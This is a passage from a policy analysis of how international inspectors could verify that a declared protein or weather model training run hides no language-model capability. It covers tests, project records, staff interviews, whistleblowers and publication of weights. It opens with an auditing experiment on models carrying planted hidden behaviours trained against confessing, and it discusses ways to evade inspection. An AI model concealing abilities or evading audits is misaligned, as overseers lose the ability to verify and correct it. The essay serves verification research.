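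The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions. On models that had learned it from examples and had the stronger training against confessing, the tool's advantage largely disappeared. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the experiment did not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a model without one.

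Verifying a protein run is easier in one respect, because the verifier knows to look mainly for language capabilities. But many of the tools in these experiments require a conversation with the model, which a protein model cannot hold, so the verifier would have to rely more on loss measurements, probes and further training.

### How much a negative result proves

If a protein model can complete English sentences written in amino-acid letters, and the developer has declared no text data or language model that would explain this, the declaration is false, because training on proteins alone could not produce that ability. A slightly lower loss on English text or a small head start in learning it is weaker evidence, because training that matches the declaration might produce the same result.

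The more likely the tests are to detect language ability, the more strongly a negative result supports the declaration. Suppose the verifier initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the model has learned English. If the tests would detect English 90 per cent of the time, a negative result lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If they would detect it only 35.5 per cent of the time, the AI agent's rate when using ordinary conversation, the chance falls only to about 7 per cent. Developers can also train models to hide abilities.

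Black and colleagues call for "rule-out" evaluations sensitive enough to show with reasonable confidence that a model lacks a harmful ability. Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors could watch a developer's staff run the tests, which would help confirm that the staff were testing the right model. But they warn that it may be impossible to prove that the tests draw out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced AI.

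For a protein model, researchers could at least measure how well inspectors detect undeclared text in the training data. They could mix small models trained on such text with models trained only on the declared data, and ask inspectors to tell them apart. If inspectors caught all of 20 models trained on the text, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because the sample is so small. The rate could be higher against a method of hiding the text that the researchers had not tried.

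## Documents, staff and inspections as evidence of purpose

Even perfect tests of a protein model would not show what its developer wants it for. The developer may want to design a medicine or a toxin, or to try out a new training method that it later plans to use on language models. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let developers study drug discovery freely, but would prohibit research into methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. To tell the two kinds of research apart, a verifier has to find out what the researchers planned, what they measured and what they did with the results.

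The measurements a team takes can reveal the purpose of a training run. A team looking for drugs compares the model's predictions with laboratory results, while a team testing a training method trains many variants and records how much compute each one needs to reach a given loss. Honest drug teams also compare some variants to choose their settings, so an inspector would ask how many such comparisons the team made and who received the results.

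### Treaties that depend on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". For example, manufacturers use thiodiglycol in ballpoint ink, but it can also be used to make mustard gas. Inspectors cannot observe a factory owner's intent, but they can ask whether the factory has more thiodiglycol than it needs to make ink. Similarly, a hospital that declares 10²⁴ FLOP to sort a few thousand scans would have to explain why it needs so much computing.

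The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar rule but no inspectorate. UN inspectors still applied this reasoning in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and eliminate the country's chemical and biological weapons. Records held by foreign suppliers, which Iraq could not have altered, showed that in 1988 it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for hospital tests, but according to UNSCOM, Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the imports would have lasted them almost two centuries. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme.

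Records can also support an innocent explanation. Before the 2003 invasion, Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the US government believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for 81-millimetre rockets, although the orders specified much tighter tolerances than rockets seemed to need. The International Atomic Energy Agency worked out why the tolerances had changed by collecting design documents, purchasing records, committee minutes and samples, and by interviewing staff. In March 2003, its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the agency had found no evidence of any purpose other than rockets. American-led investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion came to much the same conclusion.

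ElBaradei also reported that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The agency had compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government. A forger has to match details in papers that other people hold, and may not know which papers they have.

The IAEA also asks about purpose in its routine work. Under the Additional Protocol, which many states have signed to give inspectors wider access, a state declares its research related to the nuclear fuel cycle, even if that research uses no nuclear material, and its plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can then compare a new facility with plans the state submitted long before anyone questioned the facility. AI developers could file similar research plans, and they would need to explain a large training run on protein data that appeared in no earlier plan.

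### The records of a protein project

A real protein project produces documents for years before and after its largest training run, and outsiders hold copies of many of them.

| Record | Who else may hold a copy | What inspectors can check |
|---|---|---|
| Grant proposal | Funder and reviewers | Whether the stated aim predates the declaration |
| Dataset licence | Owner of the data | Whether the licensed data match the committed dataset |
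| Laboratory agreement | Partner laboratory | Whether anyone tests the model's predictions |
| Purchase orders | Suppliers and banks | Whether equipment and services suit the project |
| Pilot and failed runs | Cloud company, if the developer rents chips | Whether the team worked up to the declared run |
| Papers and conference talks | Publishers and audiences | Whether methods, results and staff match the declaration |
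| Cluster log | Cloud company, if the developer rents chips | Whether the chip-hours match the plan |

Inspectors could cross-check these records in four steps:

1. They request copies from outside holders before telling the developer which records they will examine.
2. They arrange all the records by date.
3. They trace planned work forward to the cluster log, and trace randomly chosen jobs in the log back to a plan, a budget and a named person.
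4. They ask staff separately about anything that does not match.

Tracing jobs back to their plans and the people who ran them is particularly useful for finding undeclared work. A developer can easily produce a plan for each declared run, but a randomly chosen job may have no plan or may belong to someone who does not work on proteins. Purchases may also provide clues, since a protein team has little reason to license a news archive or pay people to write sample conversations.

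Records of failed training runs are harder to fake than a polished report. Before spending millions on a large model, a team normally trains smaller ones, finds errors and changes its settings. This work leaves crash reports, messages and bills, which must be consistent with one another and with the final design. A developer that started forging these records after receiving notice of an inspection would have very little time, and could not change a foreign supplier's accounts.

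A state has more ways than a company to fabricate evidence of a training run's purpose. It can direct its own funding agency, universities and cloud providers to produce documents that match the declared purpose, and it can classify any that do not. Inspectors should therefore give more weight to records held abroad, or to those that the developer handed over before it knew their significance. But a large state could run an entire protein project without foreign partners, and this would not in itself be suspicious.

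The easiest way to deceive inspectors would be to run a genuine protein project and add some text to the training data. The grant, laboratory partners and published results would all be real, so cross-checking them would not reveal a forgery. Good records can show that drug discovery was one purpose of the run, but inspectors need the checks on data and compute to find out whether it was the only one.

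Public documents alone are a poor basis for verifying a training run's purpose, even when nobody is trying to deceive. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims in disclosures from 12 AI developers and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21 per cent of them from the information released. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims from model documentation and evaluation reports, and judged 38.1 per cent well supported and 20.1 per cent unsubstantiated. Because ordinary publications leave so many claims unsupported, an inspector needs the underlying records and should not treat a vague public description as a sign of cheating.

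### Missing records in Iraq

Inspectors can also go badly wrong when records are missing, as they did in Iraq. In 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed many weapons and kept too few records to prove it. For years afterwards, UN inspectors compared what Iraq had made or imported with what it could show it had used or destroyed, and treated the difference as unresolved.

One such difference came from an Iraqi air force document, which indicated that Iraq had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988. Iraq had declared 19,500. In January 2003, Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that the missing 6,500 bombs would have contained about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Without evidence to the contrary, he said, inspectors had to assume that these quantities were unaccounted for. In February, he cautioned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they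 exist." The American and British governments did conclude that Iraq still had chemical weapons. In 2004, the Iraq Survey Group, which had searched the country for them, judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. The group found only a small number of old, abandoned munitions.

Governments drew the wrong conclusion from sound arithmetic. Gaps like this are poor evidence of cheating when honest parties often have them too. Suppose that 60 per cent of dishonest AI projects and 30 per cent of honest ones cannot produce the records of their early runs. If an inspector initially puts the chance of cheating at 10 per cent, missing records raise it only to about 18 per cent. Research teams routinely delete failed runs to free storage, so the figure for honest projects could well be high.

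A treaty can make missing records more informative by specifying in advance which records developers must keep. If every declared project had to preserve its job logs and purchase orders for ten years, honest developers would rarely lack them. It would be unfair to apply the rule to projects that began before it took effect.

### A log of every workload

The most detailed plan for such records comes from a proposal to slow down the leading AI companies. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log all its computing, publish a summary of how it was used and have an outside auditor verify the summary. For a research job, the log would contain:

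- the owner, the type of chip, the chip-hours and the time window
- the code and datasets
- links to any jobs or AI agents that the job started, and to the agent that started it, if there was one

The links let an auditor follow a chain of automated jobs back to a person. This matters because AI agents now do much of the work at AI companies, and a job launched by an agent may have no other paperwork.

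The company would then use AI and human reviewers to divide the jobs into those that advance AI capabilities and those that don't. Dean and Larsen count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, and they acknowledge many borderline cases. The company would also estimate how much of its computing capacity was idle. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64 per cent of compute goes to capabilities research, 19 per cent to customers and 7 per cent is idle. A training run for a protein model would presumably count as non-capabilities research, unless its real purpose was to test a general training method.

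Each summary would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If falsely labelled work used one per cent of that compute, 30 independent draws would have a 26 per cent chance of including some of it, rising to 96 per cent if it used ten per cent. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a summary every two weeks. That would mean 780 draws a year, which would almost certainly include some falsely labelled work even if it used only one per cent of the compute. The auditor would still have to recognise that the description was false.

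Dean and Larsen consider the basic system too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even then. The system is still a proposal, and this figure is a forecast based on reasoning about possible attacks and countermeasures. When they posted the proposal on their blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote that they had published quickly and were not very confident in any given detail.

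An error of 6 per cent could be acceptable for showing roughly how a company divides its computing, but it is too large for verifying a single narrow run. If it applied to all the computing of a company with 100,000 H100s, it would be equivalent to 6,000 chips, which could complete a second run as large as the example protein run in about four days.

A log can also become inaccurate without anyone lying outright. Dean and Larsen particularly worry that a company under a cap would move research to outside computers or gradually relabel capabilities work as something else. They want companies to make their disclosures in documents that carry legal liability, such as financial reports, so that executives have a reason to check them. This would do little to restrain a state that cheats through its own laboratories, because the state also controls the prosecutors.

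Project records can also help auditors look for hidden computing, one of their two main tasks according to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026). For example, a supplier's invoice for chips missing from the log would suggest that the company has a second cluster.

### Interviewing the staff

Inspectors can also check whether a project employs the people it needs. A protein project should have staff who understand experimental structures and can explain why they excluded certain sequences. A team of language-model engineers with no biologists would be odd, but the presence of language-model engineers alone proves little because protein modeling and language modeling use many of the same techniques.

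Article IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues proposes interviews with researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work in related areas. It also proposes monitoring their employment and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. To judge whether this is practical, Scher and colleagues estimated how many people have the relevant skills:

| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| People critical to the most advanced AI development | Hundreds |
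| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | About a million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

Scher and colleagues reached the figure of 5,000 by counting the 2,708 contributors credited on six well-known models, then nearly doubling that number to allow for companies that do not publish such lists. Their smallest group is consistent with the estimate of David Luan, then head of an AI research laboratory at Amazon, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to develop a leading model.

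Interviewing 5,000 people is feasible. If two inspectors spent two hours with each person once a year, the interviews would take 20,000 working hours, or about 12 full-time inspectors, plus preparation and travel. Interviewing all 70,000 conference attendees would take about 165 inspectors. But the smaller groups consist of people who could build the most advanced models. Far more people could add text to a protein dataset and train a modest language model on it, so tracking the leading researchers would not rule out that kind of training.

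Interviews are most useful when inspectors ask about details that nobody thought to rehearse. Inspectors could ask several people separately which early run failed, who noticed and what the team changed, then compare the answers with the cluster log. A state can coach its staff on the purpose of a project, but it is harder to prepare them for every question about a year of ordinary work. Honest people also misremember, so inspectors should expect some discrepancies.

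Interviewees must also feel free to speak. Blix reported that by 7 March 2003 UNMOVIC had asked 38 people in Iraq for private interviews, and only ten had accepted on its terms. He said undue influence was difficult to rule out inside the country, even without an official in the room. The draft agreement would allow the researcher's home state to oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. This could protect researchers from foreign inspectors, but a researcher is unlikely to reveal a state secret while an official from that state is listening.

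### Whistleblowers and resident auditors

An employee who reports a violation can tell inspectors where to look. Under the draft, states may not punish such whistleblowers or their relatives, and confidentiality agreements cannot prevent them from reporting. States must also offer them asylum and help them travel safely. Scher and colleagues added these protections because the nuclear safeguards system has no comparable ones. They also considered payments but warn that governments may see these as bribing their citizens to defect.

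The draft also creates a serious risk for whistleblowers. It requires the inspectorate to protect their identities, but also to give the American and Chinese governments all information relevant to compliance, without filtering it. A Chinese or American engineer who reported a laboratory in their own country would need to know which rule takes priority. Even if the inspectorate removed the engineer's name, the details of the report might identify them, because few people would have known those details.

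A violation is much more likely to be reported when many people are involved. If each of 20 insiders independently had a five per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64 per cent. With three insiders, it would be 14 per cent. Adding text to a protein training run might require no more than three people, and a state could choose them for their loyalty.

Testimony can also be true without settling the question. Hussein Kamel, who had directed Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then led inspectors to a farm holding more than half a million pages of documents, which greatly expanded their knowledge of past work. Kamel told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. The Iraq Survey Group later found that this was largely correct, but inspectors could not verify it in 1995. An informant can reveal a hidden computer much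 more easily than prove that none exists.

Resident auditors can observe a project over time instead of relying on what people remember. Scher and colleagues suggest placing American and Chinese auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research. They point out that the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. At a protein laboratory, an auditor could attend planning meetings and see whether biologists used the model's predictions. The auditor would also need access to the computer systems, because someone could add text to a dataset with only a few commands and nobody nearby would notice.

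The draft provides for challenge inspections at sites without a resident auditor, with access within 24 hours. However, the whole Executive Council has to agree to each one, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council's members vote to stop it. Even so, no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

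### The cost to researchers

All this would intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. Scientists would have to explain their job changes to a foreign government, and some might avoid subjects that attract inspectors. Laboratory notebooks contain unpublished results that a competitor could use, and medical projects hold patients' records. Inspectors may also have other motives. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover on UN inspection teams in Iraq. A government that remembers this will be reluctant to let a rival's auditors work in its laboratories for years.

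The Chemical Weapons Convention tries to protect confidential information during inspections through managed access. An inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers, while inspectors choose at random which rooms to enter. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still examine pipes and take samples, but logging off the computers in an AI laboratory would hide most of the evidence.

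Random selection would suit AI projects better. A developer could hash its project files every month and give the inspectorate only the Merkle root. Inspectors would later pick a few dozen files at random and read them on site, and the hashes would show that the developer had not written those files for the inspection. But a state that planned its deception from the start could commit to false records. It would then have to keep them consistent with the cluster log and with every outside supplier's accounts for as long as the project lasted.

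## Publishing the weights so that anyone can check them

Interviews, documents and inspections all depend on access that the developer's own state can restrict. One way to avoid part of this problem is to require anyone who wants an exemption for a narrow model to publish the trained weights. Rival states and independent researchers can then test the model without asking permission, and test it again whenever someone invents a better method.

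No published draft agreement appears to require developers to release a model's weights to qualify for an exemption. The closest proposal is the *AI 2040 transparency plan* of the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants the United States and China to regulate AI development jointly. The plan would make nearly all frontier AI research public, including code and experiments, but keep the weights inside guarded data centres, because leaked weights would speed up secret projects and make misuse easier. Those concerns are weaker for a declared weather model if forecasting weather is all it can do.

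### What release adds to private inspection

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues for public scrutiny on the grounds that a cheating state might outwit a few overstretched auditors but cannot predict what analyses the public will run. The same argument applies to narrow models. A developer that hid English text in its protein data would have to defeat every test anyone thinks of for as long as copies of the weights exist.

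People think of some tests only after a model has been released. After Evo 2's release, Breslow and colleagues found that the model could learn abstract rules from examples. According to the Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later*, people had assumed that this ability depended on properties of human language, so an inspector would have had little reason to look for it in a DNA model.

Publishing the weights also means that a state doesn't have to trust an inspectorate, because it can repeat any test on its own computers. Private inspectors work under much tighter conditions. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes gathering information from AI companies for a report on risk. METR had to justify every question in advance, lawyers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them.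 For months, only a small group could discuss all the material. When METR could talk to more people, those people raised considerations the group had not thought of.

More examiners will also raise more false alarms. If 500 teams each run one test with a one per cent false alarm rate on an honest model, about five will report a violation. Some teams may also work for a rival state, but other teams can check any reported violation on the same weights file. An agreement should treat a public finding as grounds for a replay or an inspection, not as proof.

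### Four scientific releases

When Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it withheld the code and offered limited access through a website. Researchers criticised this decision, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind open sources AlphaFold 3*. Google DeepMind now publishes the code for running the model, but not for training it. Under the terms in its request form for the weights, *AlphaFold 3*, Google provides them free for non-commercial use, at its sole discretion, and forbids recipients to pass them on. Government bodies count as non-commercial, so a foreign inspectorate could apply, but Google could refuse.

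Outsiders have still learned a good deal about the model. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that AlphaFold 3 and three similar models were more accurate on test structures that resembled their training data. *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* found the same pattern for antibodies. These results are evidence that AlphaFold 3 learned from the structures its developer named, but not that it learned from nothing else.

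The ESM3 release would be of little use for verifying the largest run. The public version, ESM3-open, has 1.4 billion weights. The version that exceeded the draft agreement's ceiling has 98.5 billion and is available only through EvolutionaryScale's online service. EvolutionaryScale at first prohibited using the public version commercially or for drug development, but its current model card, *esm3-sm-open-v1*, gives the permissive MIT licence.

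Evo 2's developers released far more. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* lists the weights, training code, code for running the model and dataset, and NVIDIA's *evo2-40b* gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. Outside groups have used the release to extract training sequences from the model and to measure how much information it held about the viruses left out of its data. But they would have to repeat the whole run to confirm that the published data produced the published weights.

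In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of its weather model, Pangu-Weather, for non-commercial use. Huawei trained it on data from ERA5, a public reconstruction of past weather by a European forecasting centre. That year Selz and Craig, two researchers in Germany, tested whether the model reproduced the butterfly effect, in which tiny disturbances in the atmosphere grow rapidly, and found that it did not. Their work is encouraging for a verifier because they could examine a foreign company's model using published weights and public data.

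### What a published file doesn't prove

A released model may differ from the one its developer described. *Calpha* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the protein-folding results of BioMatrix, a biological model, from its public weights. The researchers ruled out a fault in their own decoding and left two explanations open. One is that 271 of the 449 test sequences also appeared in the public fine-tuning data. The other is that the original results may have come from separate versions for each task, whereas the public file merges them. The discrepancy may be innocent, but a verifier with only the public file would also have been unable to tell which model it was testing.

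*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) argues that even publishing the weights, code and data does not prove how a developer trained a model, because repeating the training generally gives different weights. OPEN-1B has since shown that exact repetition is possible, but most releases do not support it. Aguirre and Millet also warn that a developer could pass an audit with one model and deploy another.

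If the developer offers the model as a public service, a verifier can send the same inputs to the service and to the published copy and compare the outputs. It should expect some outputs to differ even if the weights are identical. Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, ran AlphaFold 3 on two generations of Google chips with identical weights, inputs and random seeds. In 18 per cent of 300 predictions, the top-ranked candidate structure differed between the chips. The top candidates often had almost equal scores, so small rounding differences could reorder them. The structures themselves barely changed. When Pazienza used higher precision in two parts of the calculation, results from five types of chip matched on nearly every prediction. An agreement could require those settings for the comparison.

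This works only for services the verifier can reach. Baker and colleagues point out that checks on public products cannot reveal a large private deployment.

### Tying the file to the run

A commitment made during training can connect the public file to the declared run:

1. The developer hashes every checkpoint as it is saved and publishes a Merkle root before learning which ones the verifier will examine.
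2. The verifier replays randomly chosen segments, and always the last one.
3. The developer releases the final weights with their Merkle path.
4. Anyone can hash the download and follow the path to the published root.

If the root matches, outsiders are testing the same model that the inspectors traced back to the run. They can run many more tests than the inspectors had time for, although the inspectors may have seen confidential data that outsiders never will.

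The hash has to cover the weights in an agreed format, because developers often round or rearrange them before release. AlphaFold 3 is an unusual case because Google DeepMind puts a unique identifier in each recipient's file to help enforce its terms of use, so two genuine copies have different hashes. The verifier can leave the identifier out of the hash if it is stored separately from the weights, but if it is hidden in the weights, each copy would need its own proof that it came from the committed model.

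Aguirre and Millet demonstrated another method, in which a security chip in the server signs a record linking the weights to the code and data that produced them. Their prototype covered only fine-tuning on data available online, and no outside party had audited it. A rival state would also have to trust the chip. Neither method rules out a second model trained elsewhere.

### How much to release

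| What the developer provides | What others can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | The model's abilities, traces of undeclared data, and descent from known models | Which data produced the weights |
| Weights, data and code | Whether the data contain text, and how smaller models trained on them behave | Whether these data alone produced the weights, unless someone repeats the run |
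| All of this and every checkpoint | Any segment, by replay, and when an ability appeared | Training missing from the record |
| Access in a secure room | Potentially all of the above, but only for the people admitted | Whether others should believe the inspectors |

Publishing every checkpoint lets volunteers share the audit, as with OPEN-1B, but the files are large. For a model the size of Evo 2, the final weights take about 81 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. A checkpoint that supports replay would take about 480 gigabytes at ordinary precision, so 100 of them would take about 48 terabytes.

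A secure room could be open to the public as well as to official inspectors. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would let members of the public buy computing time inside the guarded data centres and experiment on checkpoints there. A limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make it hard to steal the weights of large models, but that limit is too high for scientific models, which are small. Someone using the full limit could copy ESM3-open at 16-bit precision in 47 minutes, and the largest ESM3 in a little over two days. A room for narrow models might therefore have to release only test scores. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could run the tests and report only the conclusion, though this depends on favourable advances in AI.

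### Commercial loss and patient privacy

A developer that publishes its model gives competitors something that is expensive to make. Renting the chips alone for the example protein run would cost about $6 million at the list price Pazienza gives for an H100, $10.98 an hour. A non-commercial licence protects the developer against companies that obey it, but a foreign state could ignore it.

Licences can also obstruct the checks. Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* forbid using that genome model's weights to train other models, except where the terms allow it. A test that briefly trains a checkpoint on English might break such a rule, so an agreement would have to guarantee the right to test the weights regardless of the licence. The agreement could also let developers delay publication for a year or two and admit inspectors to a secure room in the meantime. This would preserve some of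 the developers' lead but postpone public scrutiny.

Patient privacy remains a problem even if publication is delayed, because anyone with the weights can use a verifier's tests for undeclared data to look for a particular patient's data. Nemecek and colleagues recovered planted sequences from genome models, which shows the risk, at least for small datasets. Developers can limit the influence of any one record by adding noise during training, a method called differential privacy. This usually makes the model less accurate, and it would also weaken the traces that individual undeclared documents leave.

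### Biological misuse

Biology is the hardest case, because a model that predicts useful mutations may also predict dangerous ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that biological models cannot assess intent or refuse a request, so safety depends mostly on controls outside the model. Publishing the weights removes the most important control, which is restricting who has access. Leaving viral data out of training gives only limited protection, since Maiwald and colleagues found that a little further training restored most of the missing ability.

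Publishing the weights is also irreversible. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), open weights are distinctive partly because nobody can withdraw access to them or monitor their use. If researchers discover after publication that a protein model contains a capable language model, the developer has already made that language model available to everyone. The developer should therefore publish the weights only after the model has passed the inspectors' replay and capability tests.

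Opinion on releasing biological models has moved towards graded access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing the openness of any advanced model on demonstrated safety. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks, supports proposals to keep the most hazardous abilities out of widely available models while giving accredited researchers access. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider access to its life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind for vetted developers and US government partners. The Arc Institute, by contrast, has put all of Evo 2 online.

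Vetting users makes sense for biosecurity, but a list of trusted users that one government draws up does not help its rival check the weights. If an agreement allowed vetted access instead of publication, it would have to guarantee the rival's inspectors a place on the list.

### Extending a released model

Someone could also use a published narrow model as the starting point for a broader one. The draft by Scher and colleagues would limit further training to 10²³ FLOP, but they cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, training within the limit could achieve what would take 243 times as much compute today. Their draft tries to prevent this by restricting research into more efficient training.

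For protein models the immediate danger looks small, since earlier experiments found that training a model on proteins did little to help it learn language. Training a language model on protein data has had more success. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model, on questions about 1,000 protein structures. Its average score on ten general benchmarks rose from 45.1 to 48.3 per cent, while training on shuffled answers produced no gain. Another model, Gemma, did not benefit from the protein questions. Qwen's improvement required only public protein structures and an existing language model, so keeping a protein model's weights secret would not have prevented it.

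### Where publication is a sensible condition

The case for mandatory release is strongest for weather models because the main training data are already public, other countries keep their own records of the same weather, and the potential for misuse is low. An agreement could reasonably require developers to release the weights, data, code and checkpoints.

It could require nearly as much for models of ordinary proteins trained on public databases, if a biosecurity review comes first. The review would have to consider what the model could do after further training, because leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data is not a lasting safeguard. Where a company has added its own laboratory measurements, a fair compromise is to release the weights after a delay and keep the measurements private.

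Requiring publication is a bad idea for models that could help someone design a pathogen, and for medical models trained on identifiable patients' records. For these, the verifier should rely on hashed checkpoints, replay on a machine both sides trust, and a secure room open to the rival's inspectors. A hospital could still publish a model trained only on data that patients had agreed to make public, but requiring every hospital to do this would exclude much of the medical research that the exemption is meant to protect.
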